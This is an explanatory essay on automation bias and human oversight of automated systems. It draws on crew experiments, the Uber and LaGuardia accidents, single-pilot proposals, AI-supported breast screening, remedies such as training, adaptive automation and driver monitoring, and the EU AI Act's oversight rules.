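Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with individuals, using the flight simulation and imperfect aid from the 1999 student experiment. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, according to Skitka's report to NASA. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the gauges and the map while working through two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

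Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Averaged over crews and individuals, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

If the co-pilots had been independent observers, the crews should have missed fewer than half as many unannounced events as the individuals did. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large. But it could easily have failed to detect a reduction of half a missed event per crew, so a small benefit is still possible.

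The multiplications may explain part of the result, since individuals had no such task competing for their attention. A co-pilot who noticed something also had to tell the pilot before the event ended. Real co-pilots have other work too, but real crews train to question each other, and these students had only a short practice session. A parallel study found that professional crews made both kinds of error, but it had no matching group of pilots flying alone, so it couldn't show whether the second pilot helped.

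Skitka had reasons from social psychology to expect either outcome. People often perform better in company, an effect called social facilitation. In a 1920 experiment by Allport, 93% of participants thought of more word associations with others present than alone. Robert Zajonc later proposed that company strengthens a person's dominant response. If so, a colleague's presence would make a careful checker more careful, but might not help someone who usually waits for the alarm.

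The opposite effect is social loafing, in which people try less hard because others share the task. Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen, a task much closer to monitoring.

A second observer can still help even if both people loaf. Suppose that sharing the job doubles each person's miss rate but their misses remain independent. The pair will then miss less than one person working alone only if the solo miss rate is below 25%. Observers who miss 10% alone will each miss 20% when paired, and the pair will miss 4%. If they miss 30% alone, they will each miss 60% when paired, and the pair will miss 36%.

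The crews in Skitka's experiment might have done no better than students working alone because the co-pilots were busy, because both students trusted the same aid, or because each left the checking to the other (social loafing). The experiment did not record where each student was looking, so it can't show how much loafing contributed.

### Uber's change from two operators to one

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee was supervising from the driver's seat. A year earlier, Uber had required two people in the car.

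Uber's test cars had carried two people, according to the NTSB report on the crash. The operator in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the jobs. It had installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it told investigators that using one operator allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. The operator in the crash had started her training as a tagger and switched to the combined job on 25 October.

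The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and disregarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back the brakes for one second in such cases, in case of a false alarm. It did not alert the operator during that second, so the design depended on the operator having already seen the problem.

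The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

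The NTSB described her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The software's record may well have encouraged her to look away, but streaming a show was also a deliberate breach of the rules, which is very different from a perceptual shortcut.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The test cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. The company's self-driving division also had no dedicated safety manager.

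According to the NTSB, removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. The second operator might not have seen the pedestrian, though, since the job involved looking at a laptop. The NTSB also suggested that a second operator reminds the first of their responsibilities. This benefit seems more convincing here, because few people would stream television during a shift with a colleague in the next seat. If so, the second person helps mainly by making the first person miss less, which is the reverse of social loafing.

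The NTSB's figures don't separate phone violations before the change from those after it, so they can't be used to test this. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, and the one in the passenger seat now had to watch the road as well as take notes. Pennsylvania's guidance, which the Tempe crash had influenced, called for either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph. By the time of the NTSB's report, every company testing in the state was using two operators.

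### A busy colleague and a silent alarm

Two controllers were in the tower at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026 when a landing Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck. The collision killed both pilots and sent 39 other people to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and the case mainly concerns workload and an alarm that did not sound. The controllers were directing traffic themselves, not supervising automation.

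The controller in charge of the tower was also responsible for ground traffic. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that this controller was handling an emergency involving an aircraft that had abandoned two take-offs. Meanwhile, the local controller, who managed the runways, was transmitting on both the runway and ground frequencies. Late flights had pushed traffic after 10 pm to more than double the scheduled level (Funk, 2026, *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision but didn't know*).

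At 11:37:04 pm, the local controller cleared the truck to cross the runway. The jet was about a quarter of a mile away and 130 feet above the ground. Eight seconds later, the controller told the truck to stop. He repeated the order after another eight seconds, but the truck kept gaining speed. One of the firefighters heard "stop, stop, stop" but didn't know who it was for. By the time he heard the controller name his truck, it was already on the runway.

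The airport's surface-surveillance system should have warned the controllers of the conflict, but it gave no alert because the emergency vehicles had no transponders and were too close together for the radar to track reliably. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that a replay of the system's data showed two radar returns on the taxiway, neither of which crossed onto the runway. The red lights at the runway entrance worked, and turned off about three seconds before the collision, around the time the truck reached the runway's edge.

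The failures were correlated because they had a common cause. The same emergency had occupied the second controller, given the trucks a reason to cross, and bunched them together so that the system could not track them. Multiplying the separate chances of an inattentive controller, a busy colleague and a silent alarm would have made such a crash look extremely unlikely, because that calculation assumes the failures are independent. A colleague who is busy with something else also provides much less protection than you would expect from the number of people in the room.

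Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, cautioned against blaming the accident on a distracted controller and said there was no indication that fatigue played a part. In August, the Federal Aviation Administration determined that two controllers had left work an hour early that night, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026). Their early departure is relevant to the crash only if they would otherwise have been on duty at 11.37 pm. KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* reported in late August that the NTSB's final report was probably at least six months away.

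### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this, and that it could eventually lead to flights with a single pilot throughout. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest, and the proposal would reduce the number needed.

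The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone for 2 to 2.5 hours at a time, whereas cockpit naps are now limited to 45 minutes.

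In the simulator, the crews found it hard to work together again when something interrupted a period of solo flying. One pilot had just woken up and had been out of the loop for a long time. The experiment didn't find that grogginess after sleep harmed the crews' performance, but it had few participants. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, so a pilot who has just woken up may be little help with a failure that has to be caught in two minutes.

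EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks, pilots' physical needs, and how to detect that the only pilot awake had become incapacitated. This conclusion is about whether safety can be shown, and doesn't mean that EASA measured how many more errors a lone pilot would miss. Rutten and colleagues couldn't assess some of the planned safeguards because manufacturers had not supplied the details.

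The redundancy formula suggests that a second pilot helps more with some of these dangers than with others. When one pilot suddenly falls ill, the other seldom does, so r is close to 0 and a second pilot provides nearly the full benefit. Two pilots reading the same misleading display are far more likely to make the same mistake. The experiments with crews tested only this second kind of danger, so they don't undermine the case for two pilots.

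The reactions differed mainly over whether the idea has a future. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argued that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. This claim goes further than the study's findings, which covered current cockpits. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which also represents pilots, regarded the idea as stalled for now. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). Both sides have a financial interest, since fewer pilots would mean lower costs for airlines and fewer jobs for pilots.

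AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) describes the outcome as a pause. EASA hasn't ruled out smaller crews, but it first wants new technology, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, proven in aircraft with two pilots.

### Software and the second radiologist

Breast screening provides the best evidence that fewer people can sometimes catch more. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women that compared double reading with AI-supported reading.

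According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, software in the AI group assessed each examination and assigned the most suspicious ones to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
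|---|---|---|
| Women in the group | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The rates in the table, from HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

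The gain in sensitivity is clearer, and it came without extra false alarms, so readers hadn't simply become more willing to report cancer. The figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later in the AI group. Many of the 80 or so extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, but some may have been growing too slowly to do harm.

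Some of the extra cancers were probably dangerous, since the AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). An earlier analysis found that the system cut radiologists' reading work by 44% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

The trial shows that this combination of software and radiologists can do at least as well as having two radiologists read every image. It doesn't show that software can replace a second person everywhere, because at least one radiologist read every examination and two still read the most suspicious ones. The trial also had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, or in which two radiologists read every image with it, so it can't separate the benefit of the software's help from any harm from removing a reader.

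The software and the radiologists may miss different cancers, which would help explain the result. Two radiologists have similar training, so they may be more likely to miss the same cancers than a radiologist and the software are. Sorting the images may also have helped. Cancer is more common among the examinations that the software rates as suspicious, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. The published rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

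A waterworks could copy the arrangement with software that scores each hour's readings and calls a second operator when they look odd. Its main weakness would be leaks that the software scored as normal, because only one person would see those readings, and the low score would encourage that person to expect nothing wrong. Radiologists in the trial faced the same risk with every examination they read alone, yet interval cancers did not become more common overall. However, the radiologists had to give an answer for every examination, while the operator would not have to give one for every set of readings.

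## Which remedies work, and how well?

A second person costs another salary and doesn't always help, so organisations often start with cheaper remedies. The cheapest is to tell the operator that the machine can fail.

### Changing the person

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether a warning is enough. The study used the simulated life-support system described earlier, in which an aid announces faults and diagnoses them. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them, but failed to announce two of the ten training faults for the rest, whom the experimenter told which faults they had detected.

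The students then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid announced the first nine faults correctly but not the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, those who had experienced failures also opened more readings, about 19 a minute compared with about 14 for the others.

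The experiment had only 23 usable participants, and the difference disappeared at the next unannounced fault, which about a fifth of each group missed. The other students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the first group had from the training. Such training therefore helps mainly at the first failure, which at the waterworks could be the one that drains the tank. But the students took the test on the same day as the training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the habit would last through a year of uneventful nights.

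The training had no effect on commission errors. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of students followed its advice, split almost equally between the two groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse: students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. People seem to learn that a particular function is unreliable, rather than the whole machine. Trainers would therefore need to include every important kind of failure, but they can include only the kinds they have thought of.

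*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic, stating that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That claim is compatible with these results if "prevented" means eliminated, since training that included automation failures greatly reduced one kind of error on one occasion.

Accountability works by giving people a reason to check. The pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors. In an experiment reported by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability won't help someone who can't see the evidence or has no time to look for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing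 harm without giving them the power to do it.

### Changing the task

Adaptive automation changes the machine's share of the work as the work goes on. In the simplest form, the machine hands a task back to the person for a while and then takes it over again.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the flight simulation from the complacency experiments. Some participants took over the automated gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. A US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, gives figures from an early account of this research. In the first 40 minutes, 18 non-pilots caught about 35% of the automation's failures. After the manual period, those who had taken over the gauges caught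 about 62%, more than a control group whose gauges had stayed automated.

A period of manual control helped about equally whether everyone took over at a set time or only those who had been monitoring badly did. Experienced pilots improved too. The benefit faded over time, but a second manual period restored it in a further experiment.

The manual period may have helped in the same way as Bahner's training, by showing people faults without a warning light, rather than by having them control the gauges. During the ten minutes, they had to deal with every malfunction themselves, so they saw many more faults than they had while the automation was catching most of them.

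Switching control more often has drawbacks as well as benefits. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, a survey by Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), describes an experiment in which control switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when someone has several tasks. In a driving simulator, people controlled the car better after scheduled handovers than after handovers triggered by looking away from the road for too long, probably because the second kind gives drivers control just when they know least about the traffic.

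Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a benefit of about 0.30 standard deviations for handling failures and related measures of safety, so the average person using adaptive automation does better than about 62% of people without it. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.55. The comparison groups included people with fixed automation and people working by hand, so the figure doesn't isolate the advantage over fixed automation. Workload fell by about 0.50 standard deviations.

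At the waterworks, running the pump by hand for ten minutes an hour might also preserve the manual skills that Bainbridge worried about, but none of Johnson's 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Someone out of practice could also make mistakes with the pump that the controller would not have made.

Inserting artificial targets shows people more faults without giving them control. In the earlier example, where 1% of checks showed a fault and a miss was as bad as a false alarm, an operator using the best criterion caught only 10% of faults. Suppose the company adds 100 simulated faults to every 1,000 real checks, so that about 10% of all checks show a fault. An operator who adjusts fully will lower c from 2.3 to 1.1 and catch 46% of the real faults, with the same ability to recognise them. False alarms on the 1,000 real checks will rise from fewer than one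 to about 18.

Radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancer was common, which suggests that the effect is real, although the two settings differed in other ways. The main danger of simulated faults is that an operator will mistake a real leak for another test. The software should therefore reveal that a fault was simulated only after the operator has responded, but before anyone sends out a repair crew.

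The argument for rest breaks and shorter watches is that detection falls quickly. Most of the vigilance decrement appears within about half an hour, and sooner for lifeguards, so people on a two-hour watch spend most of it performing at their worst. A long rest may not be necessary, since Mackworth's observers recovered quickly after a telephone message. But this evidence doesn't establish a safe watch length for someone supervising a nearly faultless machine, who may miss failures for other reasons.

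Every change of watch also needs a handover. The manual operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process. If two people at the waterworks swapped every 30 minutes, each could spend much of the watch catching up. Lifeguards can rotate more easily because most of what they need to know is visible in the pool.

### Changing the display

If the display showed the usual pump speed for that hour next to the current one, the waterworks operator wouldn't have to remember it. Parasuraman's 1979 experiments suggest that this would prevent a loss of sensitivity (d') mainly when events come quickly. An even better display could show the difference between the water leaving the pump and the water reaching the tank. This difference is near zero in normal running, and a late surge in demand downstream of the tank wouldn't change it. An alarm triggered by a rise in this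 difference could sound within minutes of the leak.

Every alarm needs a threshold, and a lower one misses fewer faults but gives more false alarms. Suppose the alarm's sensor has a d' of 4, twice the operator's, and a fault is present at ten of every 10,000 checks. The table compares two ordinary alarms with a two-level alarm, using the signal detection formulas.

| Alarm | Sounds when there is a fault | Sounds when there is none | Share of alarms that are real |
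|---|---|---|---|
| One sensitive alarm (c = 0) | 9.8 | 227 | 4% |
| One stricter alarm (c = 1) | 8.4 | 13.5 | 38% |
| Two levels: red (c above 2) | 5.0 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Two levels: amber (c from 1 to 2) | 3.4 | 13.2 | 21% |

The sensitive alarm catches nearly every fault, but 24 out of 25 of its alarms are false, so operators will reasonably learn to respond slowly or not at all. The stricter alarm misses one or two faults in ten, and an operator who has stopped looking at the readings will miss them too. Even a very good sensor has this tradeoff between false alarms and missed faults when faults are rare, because normal checks far outnumber faults and any of them could set off the alarm.

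The two-level alarm sounds at the same checks as the stricter one, so it catches no more faults by itself. Its advantage is that the colour indicates how likely the fault is to be real. An operator can call the repair crew at once for a red alarm and spend a minute checking the flow meters for an amber one. But about 40% of the faults it catches appear as amber, and an operator who learns that four out of five amber alarms are false may stop checking them. The calculation shows how a graded alarm could help, but whether it does depends on how operators respond to amber alarms.

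The distinction between reliance and compliance suggests that missed faults and false alarms affect people differently. Bahner and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether reliance and compliance are independent. If they aren't, frequent false alarms could also change how people monitor the system when the alarm is silent.

### Watching the watcher

A driver monitoring system has to judge from eye movements whether someone is paying attention. In Ford's version, a camera tracks the eyes and head, and software works out which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen or the central screen. The car displays a warning when the five-second timer runs out, and in some cases the chime sounds only three seconds later. As in San Antonio, a brief glance at the road usually restarts the timer.

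Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses stricter criteria, according to the NTSB. A car must warn the driver after a single look away of more than three seconds. It must also detect repeated shorter looks away, including those that add up to ten seconds within any 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count.

The San Antonio driver's record is incomplete, but we can estimate when these rules would have warned him. Each of the two chimes he heard followed a look away of either five or eight seconds. The table counts only those two looks and the ones recorded in the last five seconds.

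| Rule | Warnings before impact |
|---|---|
| Ford's five-second timer (the chimes he heard) | 29 s and 8 s |
| Euro NCAP, single look of three seconds | 31–34 s and 10–13 s |
| Euro NCAP, ten seconds in total, with no two-second look at the road after the first chime | 8–14 s |
| Euro NCAP, ten seconds in total, if a two-second look had reset the count between the two long looks | 2.6 s, or not at all |

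The three-second rule would have sounded the second chime two to five seconds earlier. The Honda was then 330 to 430 metres away, where an attentive driver could only just have seen it or would soon have been able to. Neither rule for single looks would have produced another warning in the last five seconds, because he never looked away for more than 1.6 seconds at a time. Only the ten-second total could have done so, but the data needed to tell whether it would have are missing.

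It's also uncertain whether an earlier warning would have saved anyone. The driver heard a chime eight seconds before impact, but three seconds later he was looking at the central screen. A warning can bring someone's eyes back to the road without keeping them there, so what the car does after repeated warnings may matter more than when it gives the first one. Cabrall and colleagues timed the warnings in a Tesla of about 2017, which depended on whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. The car displayed a message, then beeped, and began to slow down about 30 seconds after the first message, by which time it would have travelled a kilometre at 75 mph.

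Stricter rules could lead to such frequent warnings that careful drivers learn to ignore the chime. In the 2021 study by Morando and others, drivers supervising automation looked away from the road for nearly 11 seconds in every 30, on average. Some of that time was probably spent on mirrors and instruments, which a monitoring system may treat differently. Even so, a driver whose glances at the road all lasted less than two seconds could set off the ten-second warning on an ordinary trip.

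Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. In the test after the Philadelphia crash, the software mistook looking at a phone for looking at the road. Euro NCAP tests for phones held against the upper left or right of the steering wheel, which could partly address this problem. But it is much harder for a gaze monitor to establish that someone has seen something than that they have not looked. No camera of this kind would have caught the radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla and did not report it.

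Older systems inferred attention only from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) notes that drivers have fooled them by placing objects on the wheel.

Researchers have tried to detect inattention more directly in air traffic controllers, using brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. Aich and colleagues found 20 studies that built models to do this, with accuracies from 64% to 100%. Most tested a model on the same people whose data they had used to build it, and none validated one on live shifts. In one of the few studies that tested a model on new people, its performance dropped markedly. Two systems changed the level of automation when a controller's brain activity crossed a threshold, but researchers tested them in simulators, with 12 and 14 participants.

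Even a highly accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts if lapses are rare. Suppose a controller's attention lapses during five of the 480 minutes in a shift. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others is about 95% accurate, but about 24 of its 28 alerts will be false. Aich and colleagues therefore want researchers to report detection and false-alarm rates, test their models on new controllers, run those tests during real shifts, and specify what should happen after an alert. None of the 34 studies in their review met all four conditions.

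### Making a late response survivable

All these remedies are meant to get a timely response from a person. The alternative is to design a system that doesn't need that response. Cabrall and colleagues list "avoid the role" first among their six kinds of solution, yet fewer than about 5% of the influential studies they surveyed recommended it. They quote Banks and others, who watched drivers use Tesla's Autopilot and concluded that the only viable options were for the person to drive or for the car to drive without needing supervision.

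At the waterworks, a controller could compare the two flow meters, close a valve to isolate the leaking pipe, and telephone an engineer. A larger tank, holding enough water for three hours, would give an engineer asleep at home time to respond, so nobody would have to watch a number all night. The first forty minutes would no longer depend on one person's attention, but the engineer would still need the skill to repair the fault, so Bainbridge's concern about lost practice remains.

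A car on a motorway has less time and fewer safe states. If it stops in its lane, it becomes an obstacle like those the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit. A fallback also has to detect that something is wrong, and neither Ford recognised the danger in time to brake.

One way round this is to limit the machine to conditions that it can handle alone. Suppose that a car reliably detects a stopped vehicle R metres ahead, takes t seconds to begin braking, and then slows by a metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it can stop in time if

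vt + v²/2a ≤ R

As an illustration, a car that detects an obstacle 60 metres ahead, starts braking half a second later and slows at 7 metres per second squared can stop in time from at most about 26 metres per second, or 57 mph. A wet road would lower that limit. At 75 mph, the car would need to detect the obstacle from 97 metres. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph, which the NTSB considers far beyond what current emergency braking can handle. Drivers can also switch off emergency braking while the automation is steering.

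A lower speed limit would make the automation less attractive, and some people would drive by hand instead, which has its own risks. Another option is to keep drivers physically involved. In one simulator study that Cabrall and colleagues describe, safety improved when the steering wheel gently pushed towards the right path while the driver kept steering. Such a driver can still look away, but has a reason to look back because the car isn't doing all the steering.

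For AI systems that make decisions or produce documents, a designer can often delay an action until someone has reviewed it, or make it easy to reverse. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from reviewing results collected over days or weeks for problems. Reviewing collected results can reveal a bias that no individual case would, and the reviewer can do it while rested, but it comes too late to prevent harm that is immediate and permanent.

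### What the rules require

The European Union has the firmest legal requirement for monitoring drivers. Since 2024, new car models have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, and since July 2026 all new vehicles have needed one. The rule applies whether the person is driving by hand or supervising partial automation. A manufacturer can still sell a car that fails Euro NCAP's separate criteria, but the car won't get a top safety rating.

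The United States has no equivalent federal standard. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent recommendations to the Department of Transportation, the road safety regulator NHTSA, and Ford, and asked for replies within 90 days. It asked NHTSA to require that all new cars with partial automation have systems that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and that can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It asked the department for guidelines on maximum speeds that reflect what the automation can do. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and to limit speeding.

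The NTSB investigates accidents but can't make rules, so these recommendations aren't binding. Its recommendations in this area have had mixed results. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to work together on standards for driver monitoring. According to the NTSB, NHTSA reported in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, and said it could develop standards on its own.

For AI more generally, the main rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Among other things, they must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

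As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether a company already has to comply depends on the outcome of that proposal and on what its system does.

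The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. Bahner's students and those in Skitka's 1999 experiment all knew that their aids could fail, yet many still missed what the aids didn't report. Neither experiment included an unwarned group, so awareness may still have prevented some errors. In Skitka's training experiment, which did compare different instructions, learning about automation bias helped people reject wrong advice but didn't help them notice when advice was missing. A company that wanted more than formal compliance could plant errors in its system's output and let overseers practise finding them.

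A remedy would also have to give overseers a job that a person can do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests, telling them that university rules required a human check. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the system was likely to grade wrongly. This uses limited time well if they know where the system fails, but it is also a perceptual shortcut, and they would miss errors in the answers they skipped.
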